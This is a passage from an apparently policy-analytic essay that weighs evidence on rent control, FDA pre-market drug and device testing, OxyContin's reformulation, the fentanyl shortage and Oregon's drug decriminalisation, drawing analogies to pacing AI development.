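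The best argument for rent control is that it insures tenants against sharp rent increases. A homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage knows next year's payment, but a renter may face a 20 percent increase and cannot buy insurance against it. Moving somewhere cheaper is a poor remedy for someone whose job, parents and children's school are all nearby. Diamond and colleagues accept this argument, and their results fit it, since the cap did most to keep older and long-term tenants in their homes. They suggest that the government could provide the insurance instead. That would spread the cost among taxpayers and give landlords no reason to convert their buildings, but it would need a budget, whereas a cap costs the city little up front.

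Exempting new buildings from rent control answers only part of the objection that it reduces the housing supply. San Francisco exempted new buildings and still lost rental homes, because owners converted old buildings or replaced them with exempt ones. A city that wants to keep its rentals would also have to restrict conversions.

### Do lower rents save lives?

High rents and evictions are associated with early death. *The impacts of rent burden and eviction on mortality* (Graetz, Gershenson and colleagues, 2024) linked 6.6 million American renters in the 2000 census to death records up to 2019. Middle-aged renters who spent half their income on rent had 9 percent higher mortality than those who spent 30 percent, after adjustment for income, education, disability and other factors. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of income going to rent over about a decade was associated with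 8 percent higher mortality, and a court eviction order with 40 percent higher mortality. In Sweden, *Evictions and short-term all-cause mortality* (Rojas, 2016) found that evicted people had about 1.6 times the odds of dying within three years.

Housing surely doesn't cause all of this. An illness can make someone lose their job and then their home, and *Synthesizing the links between secure housing tenure and health* identifies such reverse causation as a common weakness of this research. Graetz and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting for disability and changes in income, but could not eliminate it.

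None of these studies tested rent control, and even a fully causal link would not show that rent control saves lives. If rents rise by 5.1 percent, a tenant who spends 30 percent of income on rent will spend 31.5 percent. On the figures from Graetz and colleagues, that would raise mortality by about 1 percent, a small increase that would apply to a great many people. By the same logic, lower rents would reduce mortality among covered tenants. In the San Francisco model, tenants' gains and losses cancel out in money, so we can't tell whether deaths would rise or fall on net. The effect on evictions is also unclear, because a cap prevents some tenants from being priced out while giving landlords a reason to remove others.

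### Who gets to vote on it

San Francisco's rent cap on small buildings is more than thirty years old, while St. Paul cut its own back within months. One reason is that California law limits what its cities can change. Another may be that St. Paul's costs soon appeared in property values and building permits, and fell on owners and developers who could complain to the council. San Francisco's loss of rentals built up over a decade or more, and many of the people it hurt did not live there in 1994. Diamond and colleagues point out that future tenants cannot vote against rent control, unlike the current tenants who gain from it and can vote for it.

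Demand for new caps remains strong. Massachusetts banned rent control in 1994, the same year that San Francisco extended it. Campaigners hoped to reverse the ban with a November 2026 ballot question that would have limited rent increases statewide to 5 percent or inflation, whichever was lower. It would also have barred landlords from resetting rents between tenants (Smith, 2026, *Mass. Supreme Judicial Court strikes rent control question on the ballot*). The state's highest court removed the question in June because it exempted housing run for religious purposes, and the state constitution bars ballot initiatives on religious matters. The campaign called the problem "easily fixable" (Dorchester Reporter, 2026, *SJC knocks rent control off ballot in November, citing religious element*).

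The politics of AI pacing would differ from those of rent control because the benefits would be harder to see. A tenant can see the benefit of a cap in next month's rent, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that slower AI development prevented. Established developers shielded from new competitors might be the only beneficiaries who could easily see their gain. The lesson about exemptions applies more directly. Landlords moved their property into whatever the law exempted, and AI developers would have the same reason to look for projects just outside a pacing rule.

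## Does testing medicines before sale cost more lives than it saves?

Medicine approval resembles AI pacing more closely than speed limits or rent control do, because it keeps new products off the market until their makers have tested them. Economists and doctors have argued since the early 1970s about whether the American system causes more deaths than it prevents, but nobody has a reliable count of either. There is better evidence about when doctors learn enough from a test to justify the wait.

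### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that some women took during pregnancy. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom had severely deformed limbs. Doctors in West Germany noticed the epidemic of birth defects in 1961. The drug never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked the company's application. She thought the company had not tested the drug properly.

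Some Americans took thalidomide even though it was not approved for sale, because the law put almost no limits on experimental use. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and about 20,000 patients took them, including 624 women known to be pregnant. The tablets caused deformities in ten babies. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

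Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it unless the agency objected within 60 days. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to get permission before testing a drug on people and to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Most of the later argument is about this second rule, the proof-of-efficacy requirement. It would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

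The new rules meant much more work for drug companies. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) reports that by 1976 developing a drug cost 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

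### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit analysis of the 1962 law. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), its main result was that companies introduced 16 drugs with new active ingredients each year, compared with the about 41 that trends in the drug market suggested they would have introduced without the law.

That would be good news if the missing 25 drugs were useless. Peltzman couldn't examine drugs that never reached the market, so he studied demand for the ones that did. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later, either before or after 1962. He concluded that doctors had never wasted much money on useless drugs, so the law had little waste to prevent.

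Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through the loss of new drugs and of information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

These figures are in money, not lives. Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He thought the law had not yet prevented many drug disasters or held up any extraordinary advance. But he also thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide in return for faster progress.

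### How well does the estimate hold up?

Gieringer points out that the fall in new drugs began some months before the law took effect, and that other countries had a similar decline. Drug companies may also have become more cautious on their own, because thalidomide had frightened the public.

Peltzman compared the United States with Britain and found that American drug introductions fell by 54 percent relative to British ones. American introductions fell from 41 to 16, which implies that British introductions fell by only about 15 percent, so most of the American decline had an American cause. The comparison may understate the law's effect, because British companies that hoped to sell in America also had to meet the American rules. A later study by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, also found that regulation had cut new drugs by 60 percent. The law probably caused much of the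 fall, though not all of it.

The value of the missing drugs is harder to estimate. At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials testified that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that "important" was a subjective label, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change.

The weakest part of Peltzman's analysis is its inference from demand, which assumes that doctors discover within four years whether a drug works. Seidman notes that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. A single doctor sees too few patients to tell whether a drug works, and many patients recover or die regardless of what they take. Steady demand may therefore mean that the drugs were good or that nobody could tell they were bad. Doctors did learn something, because drugs that the American Medical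 Association called ineffective lost market share over time. But such drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before, which is a problem for the law's defenders.

At the hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that was available in Britain but not in America. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, answered that his case rested equally on drugs that nobody had developed. The pharmacologist William Wardell did name such drugs. He compared the drugs introduced in the two countries between 1962 and 1971, and concluded that Britain had gained from getting effective drugs sooner and had suffered little extra harm from side effects.

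Wardell's work persuaded the FDA, though Peltzman's had not. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff blamed one official who distrusted everything the companies told him. The FDA then removed some bottlenecks, and Wardell testified in 1974 that it had "improved markedly". So part of the delay came from poor management, which the agency could fix while still requiring proof that drugs worked.

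### Counting deaths on both sides

Gieringer, who wanted to replace compulsory approval with warnings to patients, tried to count lives instead of dollars. He estimated that new drugs lowered the yearly American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, mostly by controlling blood pressure and preventing strokes. If a one-year delay in approval postpones all such gains by a year, it causes 37,000 to 76,000 additional deaths per decade.

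Gieringer counted the harm from bad drugs, mostly in countries with looser rules. Besides thalidomide, the worst cases were an asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in the 1960s and a diarrhoea drug that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. Each of the three might have caused up to 10,000 casualties in the United States, many of them injuries rather than deaths. Gieringer doubted that testing before sale would have caught the problems with the inhaler or the diarrhoea drug. Even if it had caught all three, a one-year delay would have killed more people than testing would have protected.

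This comparison makes delay look worse than it probably was. Gieringer's estimates of what drugs achieved are partly guesses, made after talking to medical experts. Factors other than approval also limited the benefit of drugs. In the early 1960s, years after effective drugs arrived, only about 12 percent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, and the big improvement came after a public education campaign in the 1970s.

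The list of disasters also leaves out most of the harm that requiring proof of efficacy is meant to prevent. When someone takes a useless heart drug instead of a good one and dies of heart disease, nobody blames the drug. The victims of useless medicines are therefore as hard to identify as the victims of delayed approval.

Gieringer's best example is timolol, one of the heart drugs called beta blockers. In November 1981 the FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a study had shown that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, about 4,000 to 5,800 people died while the FDA was deciding. Gieringer also gives a figure of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, counting from 1974, when the first clinical evidence appeared. The smaller figure is much more convincing. In 1974 doctors had hints that beta blockers worked, and could already prescribe a similar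 one, propranolol. By 1981 they had good evidence, and patients were waiting for the FDA to act on it.

### Waiting for the agency

A drug can be late because its maker is still running trials, or because the FDA has not finished reviewing the results. Only the trials produce new evidence, so shortening the review should reduce safety less than shortening the trials.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for meeting performance goals, and approval times fell. Philipson and colleagues, whom Mulligan cites, found that patients and companies gained a lot and that the loss in safety was minimal.

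Generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, are an even clearer case because doctors already know what the drugs do. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic, but in 2015 the median approval took 42 months. After a change of law and leadership in 2017, approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month. Inflation-adjusted prescription prices fell by 1.5 percent over two years, after rising by 3.7 percent over the previous two. But approvals and prices are only loosely linked, since prices fell by another 5.1 percent over the next two years even though approvals slowed to 61 a month.

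### What would an earlier COVID-19 vaccine have been worth?

The benefits of an unavailable drug are usually guesswork, but the purpose of a COVID-19 vaccine was clear, so Mulligan could estimate the harm from a six-month delay. About 500,000 Americans a year were dying of the disease. A vaccine that prevented 90 percent of those deaths would have saved about 225,000 people in six months, if nobody changed their behaviour.

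Mulligan values each of these lives at only $2.1 million, because most of those who died were old or already ill and had few healthy years left. At that value, the deaths alone come to $0.47 trillion. He estimates the total harm at between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion using a second method, which counts the work, schooling and ordinary life that people gave up to avoid infection.

This is the harm from each six months of delay, but the FDA did not necessarily waste six months. Moderna made its first batch for clinical trials by 7 February 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Researchers spent much of that time testing whether it worked. Companies also had to build up production, and had distributed only about 14 million doses of the two authorised vaccines by the end of the year. But when a disease kills 500,000 people a year, even one month of unnecessary delay leads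 to tens of thousands of deaths.

Mulligan adds that the wait pushed people towards substitutes that nobody had to test. Schools could close without proof that closing was safe or effective, and Mulligan argues that it was neither. The warning about substitution is fair, but the FDA isn't to blame for the first closures, because most states shut their schools on 16 March 2020, the day Moderna first gave its vaccine to a human volunteer.

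### Choosing which mistake to make

A drug trial can give the wrong answer by chance, so the FDA has to decide how strong the results must be. By convention, an ineffective drug should have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Trials are usually large enough to give an effective drug an 80 percent chance of passing.

Suppose companies test 80 drugs, of which 40 work and 40 do not. At the usual pass mark, one worthless drug passes and eight effective drugs fail. If the regulator lowers the pass mark until a worthless drug has a 20 percent chance of passing, eight worthless drugs pass and one effective drug fails.

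Now suppose that each worthless drug kills 100 people through side effects, and that rejecting a good drug leads to 500 deaths if it treats a deadly disease and 20 if it treats a mild one.

| | Usual pass mark | Lower pass mark |
|---|---:|---:|
| False approvals | 1 | 8 |
| False rejections | 8 | 1 |
| Deaths from both errors, deadly disease | 4,100 | 1,300 |
| Deaths from both errors, mild disease | 260 | 820 |

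The lower pass mark saves 2,800 lives if the disease is deadly but loses 560 if it is mild. A regulator who uses the same pass mark for both will be too strict with drugs for the deadly disease or too lenient with drugs for the mild one.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) did this calculation with real data in an early version of the paper by Isakov and colleagues. They rated each disease's severity from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability it causes among people who have it, and rated the side effects of treatment at 0.07 on the same scale. They also counted the harm done during the trial, since a longer trial exposes more people to a drug that may not work and makes everyone else wait longer for one that does. The table shows some of their results.

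| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a worthless drug |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the published version, the best rate is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the early version, the usual 2.5 percent was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. All 25 were among the leading causes of early death, so for milder illnesses the usual rate would probably be too lenient more often than too strict.

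The results depend on assuming that half of the drugs in such trials work. If only a quarter did, the same formula would lower the best rate for pancreatic cancer to roughly 10 percent, which is still four times the usual standard. The averages also hide differences between patients with the same disease. Prostate cancer scores low because many men live with it for years, but a man with an advanced tumour has more in common with a pancreatic cancer patient. Neither problem changes the general conclusion that someone who will soon die without a new treatment should be able to get one on weaker evidence.

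The FDA already reviews drugs for serious conditions faster, but the early version of the paper found no sign in the agency's published descriptions that it lowers the statistical pass mark for them. In January 2026 the agency moved towards more flexible methods by issuing draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) notes that the agency had issued such guidance for medical devices in 2010. However, the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the first design method in the draft calibrates the trial to the old false-approval rate, so a company could use Bayesian methods and still face the same pass mark.

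### When is a test worth the wait?

Two studies of medical devices seem to disagree on this question. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2018) examines coronary stents, which hold open narrowed arteries in the heart. Between 2004 and 2013, the European Union required proof only that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it was effective. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached the United States arrived ten months later than in Europe.

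In return, Americans got better information. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85 percent of the stents with FDA approval but only 20 percent of those sold solely in Europe, and the trials of the FDA-approved stents were almost five times as large. When a stent sold in Europe was going through an American trial, its use in Europe became steadier and rose over time, which suggests that European doctors were also learning from the results. Grennan and Town found neither change for stents without such a trial.

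The study found almost no sign that European doctors learned from using the stents, since nobody was systematically recording which patients did well. This weakens Peltzman's method, which relied on doctors learning from use.

Grennan and Town then used a model of the market to estimate the best trial length. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy, while Europe would have gained from requiring trials at least 16 months longer. The model values stents using doctors' choices and prices, not lives saved. It also leaves out products that companies never tried to develop because they expected expensive trials, so it may make strict testing look somewhat better than it is.

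*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for established types of medical device. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence. For Class II, companies need only show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for Class I they generally just register their factory.

When the FDA moved devices such as soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, patents and new device submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent compared with similar devices. The number of new companies entering each market rose by 600 percent, but only from about one per decade to seven. Serious adverse events did not rise by a statistically significant amount. That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the FDA made only 12 such changes on its own initiative and Rogers's preferred estimate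 suggests that hospitalisations increased.

Moving simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on innovation but cut the price of related medical procedures by 32 percent. Surprisingly, hospitalisations linked to these devices fell by 61 to 71 percent. Rogers argues that FDA clearance had helped protect manufacturers in court, and that losing this protection led them to make their products safer. The improvement was larger among big companies, which have more money to lose, whereas a small company can escape a large claim by going bankrupt.

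Changes in reporting might also explain the fall. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Fiedler notes that the FDA's database of adverse events added new types of report in 1991, 1993 and 1996, close to when many of the Class II devices changed class. That makes the years before and after hard to compare. Rogers found similar results after adjusting for how often doctors used some of the devices, and found no improvement after a 2015 deregulation of devices that had no legal protection to lose. The 2015 result fits the lawsuit explanation, but we would also expect it if changes in the database had produced the earlier fall. So the evidence that deregulation made devices safer is shaky, though there is fairly strong evidence that it encouraged innovation.

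The two studies are compatible because they looked at products of different ages. A new stent might be better or worse than the old ones, and doctors in Europe could find out only through a trial. By the time the FDA relaxed its rules for ventilator tubing, manufacturers knew how it tended to fail, so another review before sale would have revealed little. Rogers finds that safety tended to improve when the FDA moved a device out of Class III at least 30 years after its introduction, or out of Class II after at least 63 years. These cutoffs are rough because they come from lines fitted through scattered results.

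Better monitoring after sale could also shorten the wait for new products. Grennan and Town estimate that if doctors could learn as much from everyday use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the best policy would raise the total benefit from stents by 15 to 18 percent.

### Faster reviews at a short-staffed agency

In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, launched a pilot that gave selected companies vouchers for a drug review lasting one to two months. The drugs had to serve one of five national priorities, and the agency awarded 22 vouchers (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). It has awarded none since Makary left in May 2026. The US health department says the pilot continues, but *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency has quietly shelved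 it.

The vouchers shortened the review, not the trials, and the review is the right place to save time. But a review can be too short. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Barrie (2026), in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*, reports that other experts questioned how the agency chose the winners.

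The FDA is also short of staff, as it is still recovering from a mass departure in 2025 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). With too few reviewers, rushing 22 drugs through is likely to slow down the others. Hiring more reviewers would speed up review of every drug in the queue, and the results of the fees introduced in 1992 suggest that this can be done without much loss of safety.

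### What would a pause in AI teach anyone?

The stent study suggests that delay is worthwhile when it produces information that people would not get by using the product. AI pacing would have to meet the same standard. If developers and regulators spent the extra time finding out whether AI systems were dangerous, a slowdown could work like a clinical trial. If they just waited, the slowdown would be more like the 42-month queue for generics, and could hold up useful things such as medicines found with AI.

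Advanced AI is more like a new stent than ventilator tubing, and that favours testing it before release. It may never become a mature product in Rogers's sense, because developers replace their systems every few months. Lawsuits would be a poor substitute for testing, since no company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that killed millions.

A clinical trial measures a drug's risks by giving it to a thousand or more patients and counting what happens to them. Nobody can measure the risk of a global catastrophe that way. Even thalidomide's danger became known because babies in Europe were injured, and later animal experiments often failed to reproduce the harm. Gieringer argues that if every country had been as cautious as the United States, the FDA might eventually have approved the drug. Americans were safe partly because people elsewhere took it first, and nobody could count on a similar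 warning if an AI system endangered every country at once.

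## When does restricting one drug push people to a deadlier one?

Medicine approval delays drugs that nobody is taking yet. When a rule restricts a drug that people already use and may be addicted to, the rule's effect on deaths depends on what they take instead. In 2010 a change to one American painkiller led many people to switch to heroin, and economists have estimated the resulting deaths.

### A pill that was harder to crush

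OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller similar to morphine. Purdue Pharma launched it in 1996 as a pill that released its dose over 12 hours. Anyone who crushed or dissolved the pill got the whole dose at once, which made it popular as a recreational drug and easy to overdose on. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that was hard to crush or dissolve.

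Purdue chose to change its product rather than being forced to by a ban. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a study of industry documents, links the decision to commercial rivalry and growing pressure from regulators. But the change worked much like a restriction, because it removed the most abusable form of a common drug from the whole country at once. Patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same pain relief as before.

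The direct effect was large. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014, according to the national survey used by Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. No state had kept the old pill, so they studied what people took instead by comparing states where misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before the change, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island.

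Until 2010, heroin death rates in high-misuse and low-misuse states were similar and followed the same trend. From 2011 they rose much faster in the high-misuse states. The estimates imply that for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin, about three more died with heroin in their system in 2013. Nationally, the heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues calculate that it would have risen by only 21 percent without the new pill, which would mean the pill caused as much as 80 percent of the increase.

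Evans, Lieber and Power, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion from the timing. They searched monthly data for when the trend in heroin deaths changed, and found that it changed the month after Purdue withdrew the old pill. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they add that none of the seven other opioids tracked by the Drug Enforcement Administration had a similar downturn at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation.

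Deaths from prescription opioids had been climbing quickly and levelled off after the change. But heroin deaths rose by about as much as prescription deaths fell below their old trend, so the combined total did not fall. Alpert and colleagues also found no reduction in total overdose deaths, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction. The new pill probably saved few lives on net, if any, in its first three years.

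### The toll after fentanyl arrived

Using data up to 2017, Powell and Pacula (2021) found in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* that the harm from the reformulation had grown. They were looking for a later benefit, since a pill that is hard to abuse should create fewer new addicts, even if existing ones switch to heroin.

They think this happened because the new pill gave heroin dealers many more customers. From about 2013, suppliers began stretching heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that is cheap to make and far stronger. Fentanyl then turned up in other drugs. Cocaine deaths also rose more in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest, but the increase was clear only for deaths that also involved synthetic opioids.

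Powell and Pacula measure exposure in standard deviations, a unit for how much states typically differ. A state with exposure one standard deviation above average had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. More people in the exposed states also entered treatment for opioid addiction for the first time, the opposite of what we would expect if the new pill had prevented addiction.

They also estimate that, nationwide, the new pill raised the overdose death rate by 14 percent in 2013 and had more than doubled it by 2017, adding 11.6 deaths per 100,000 people. That would be about 38,000 deaths that year.

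The national figure is much less reliable than the comparison between states. It is an estimate for a hypothetical country where nobody had ever misused OxyContin, which is far outside the range of the data. Fentanyl also reached the eastern states years before the western ones. If it happened to arrive first in places with a lot of OxyContin misuse, the estimate attributes some deaths to the pill that had another cause. Powell and Pacula argue that fentanyl followed demand, and high-misuse states were scattered around the country, so the pill probably did increase deaths in the long run. The claim that it caused half of all overdose deaths in 2017 is much less credible.

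### How strong is the case against the new pill?

Some researchers doubt that restrictions on painkillers caused the heroin epidemic. Heroin use was already rising before 2010, as noted in a review that Alpert and colleagues cite. Alpert and colleagues reply that a slow rise from 2007 does not explain why deaths suddenly accelerated in 2010. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the research on restrictions limited and mixed, and notes that only a small proportion of people with opioid prescriptions seem to move on to heroin.

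Even if only a small proportion of users switch to heroin, that can be a lot of people. About 4.3 million Americans used pain medicines non-medically in 2014, and if 5 percent had switched to heroin, there would have been more than 200,000 new heroin users. Heroin killed a little over 10,000 people that year. In one small survey of OxyContin users, a third had replaced it with other drugs after the change, and 70 percent of that group had chosen heroin.

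Other restrictions on painkillers have had better results. Powell and Pacula cite studies in which misuse or overdoses fell after states introduced databases of patients' past prescriptions, regulated pain clinics or outlawed collecting prescriptions from several doctors ("doctor shopping"). The evidence on databases is mixed. They seem to work best when doctors have to check them, but some studies link them to more heroin deaths.

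Limiting a patient's first prescription should carry less risk of substitution. Someone who gets three days of pills after a tooth extraction, instead of thirty, is unlikely to look for a dealer when they run out. But this is mostly inferred from how addiction works, because the studies of databases and clinic laws cover both new patients and long-term users. The new OxyContin pill was also meant to protect people who were not yet addicted, but Powell and Pacula found no sign by 2017 that it had.

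### Does prohibition make drugs stronger?

Opponents of drug prohibition often argue that it favours the most potent drugs. A smuggler's risk depends partly on the size of the package, while customers pay for the effect. If one drug is 50 times stronger than another, a smuggler can fit 50 times as many doses into the same suitcase. By the same reasoning, a bootlegger in the 1920s would rather have carried whisky than beer.

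The move from heroin to fentanyl fits this argument, but heroin had already been illegal in the United States for generations, so prohibition alone cannot explain why fentanyl took over much of the market in the 2010s. Fentanyl would also have appealed to dealers simply because it was cheap. Illegality probably mattered more because it left buyers without the labels that tell a pharmacy's customers how strong a pill is. A dealer's customers may not even know that their heroin or cocaine contains fentanyl.

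Prohibition also does not easily explain differences within the United States, since federal law is the same everywhere. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026), a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), compares fentanyl powder with counterfeit pills, which are generally weaker. Powder was the more common form at overdose deaths in the Northeast, Midwest and South throughout 2023–2025, but the West switched from pills to powder during those years. Fentanyl concentrations in the urine of western patients in addiction treatment fell by 59 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. They then rose by 268 percent in two years, to about 50 percent above their early 2023 level.

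A shortage does not always make drugs stronger. Petrova (2026) reports in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* that the average purity of fentanyl powder seized by US authorities fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 11 percent by the end of 2024. Dealers who run short tend to dilute what they have. Over a longer period, producers may switch drugs, and a post from the Cato Institute warns that they could turn to nitazenes, a family of potent synthetic opioids that need different ingredients. Smugglers have a reason to prefer strong drugs, but we can't reliably predict from this which drug will take over or when.

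### Did a fentanyl shortage save lives?

US overdose deaths fell from 112,418 in the year to August 2023 to an estimated 66,937 in the year to April 2026 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). If a fentanyl shortage caused much of that fall, restricting the supply of a drug can save many lives even when its users are addicted.

*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), by Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, argues that it did. Besides the drop in purity, the number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Drug users on Reddit began complaining of a "drought" in July 2023. Canada's opioid deaths started to decline in the same quarter, even though Canadian traffickers mostly make their own fentanyl and Americans get theirs from Mexico. Producers in Canada and Mexico both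 rely on chemicals from China, so Vangelov and colleagues suggest that Chinese controls on those chemicals may have caused the shortage.

The evidence for a shortage is stronger than the evidence for its cause. China agreed to closer cooperation on drugs when President Biden met President Xi in November 2023, but by then American deaths had been falling for months, and the Reddit complaints had begun four months earlier. The agreement may have prolonged the shortage, but something else must have started it. Chinese officials could have acted earlier, or suppliers could have grown nervous before any formal change.

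Dasgupta warns against attributing the fall in deaths to any single cause. By his count, death rates in 45 states had peaked before mid-2023, so a shortage that began that summer cannot be why they stopped rising there. But the steepest falls in all four regions came in 2024, while purity was dropping, as we would expect if the shortage sped up a decline that had already begun in much of the country.

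The pandemic might also explain part of the pattern. The epidemiologists Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, whose work the Cato post describes, argue that COVID-19 pushed overdose deaths above their long-term trend and that deaths later fell back towards it. But Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, found that deaths in 2024 fell well below that trend, so a return to it does not fully explain the decline. The pandemic may also have killed many of the people most likely to overdose, which could account for some of the difference.

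According to a Brookings essay co-written by an author of the supply-shock paper, deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed roughly flat. The cause of the decline was therefore probably specific to fentanyl. That fits a shortage, but it also fits wider use of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses but not cocaine overdoses. The CDC lists naloxone, better access to treatment and changes in the drug supply as possible causes, but according to *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026), the agency has not estimated how much each contributed.

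The fentanyl shortage probably saved many lives. Naloxone cannot explain why fentanyl became weaker, and Canada's deaths fell at about the same time despite very different policies. In Australia, opioid overdose deaths fell by 60 percent during a heroin shortage in the early 2000s. But nobody knows how much of the American decline the fentanyl shortage caused.

It may not last, either. Driscoll (2026) reports in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* that earlier controls on drug ingredients often worked only briefly. When the United States restricted the ingredients of methamphetamine, for example, producers found unregulated ones. Dasgupta writes that China's own 2018 ban on making fentanyl gave Mexican producers an opening. The American Economic Association mentions that this is usually called the "balloon" effect, because squeezing a balloon in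 one place makes it bulge in another.

### Oregon's bad timing

On 1 February 2021 Oregon became the first US state to decriminalise the possession of small amounts of any drug, under a ballot initiative called Measure 110. Overdose deaths then rose sharply. The economist Noah Spencer estimated that the measure caused 182 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 percent. In 2024 the state made possession a crime again.

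But fentanyl also spread rapidly through Oregon's drug market in the first half of 2021. *Drug decriminalization, fentanyl, and fatal overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) used data from 48 other states and Washington, DC, to estimate how many people would have died in Oregon without Measure 110. It measured fentanyl's spread by its share of the drug samples that forensic laboratories reported.

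Without adjusting for fentanyl, Measure 110 appeared to add 1.83 deaths per 100,000 people every six months. In a state of 4.2 million people, that is about 155 deaths a year, close to Spencer's estimate. After adjusting for fentanyl, the estimated effect was a reduction of 0.51 deaths per 100,000 every six months, too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error ranges from roughly 145 fewer deaths a year to 60 more. Measure 110 may therefore have caused or prevented some deaths, but it probably did not cause most of the increase.

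This adjustment would hide some of the harm if decriminalisation had attracted fentanyl to Oregon. That seems unlikely, because fentanyl was moving west anyway and deaths also rose when it reached states that had not decriminalised drugs. Researchers at Portland State University later also attributed the rise in Oregon's overdose deaths to fentanyl and the pandemic. One of them, Brian Renauer, criticises Spencer's estimate in Van Wing (2025), *New study finds Oregon’s Measure 110 not linked to overdose deaths*, but admits to not knowing the details of Spencer's method. Zoorob and colleagues give a better reason to doubt the estimate. They reproduced a similar increase and showed that it depended on leaving out fentanyl.

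Measure 110 was also a poor test of its own design, which was to move people from the courts into treatment. Renauer says new programmes only started getting money and staff about a year after decriminalisation. Because the measure decriminalised only possession, drug users still bought from the same illegal dealers, so Oregon's experience does not show whether a legal supply would have protected them from fentanyl.

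### When substitution defeats a restriction

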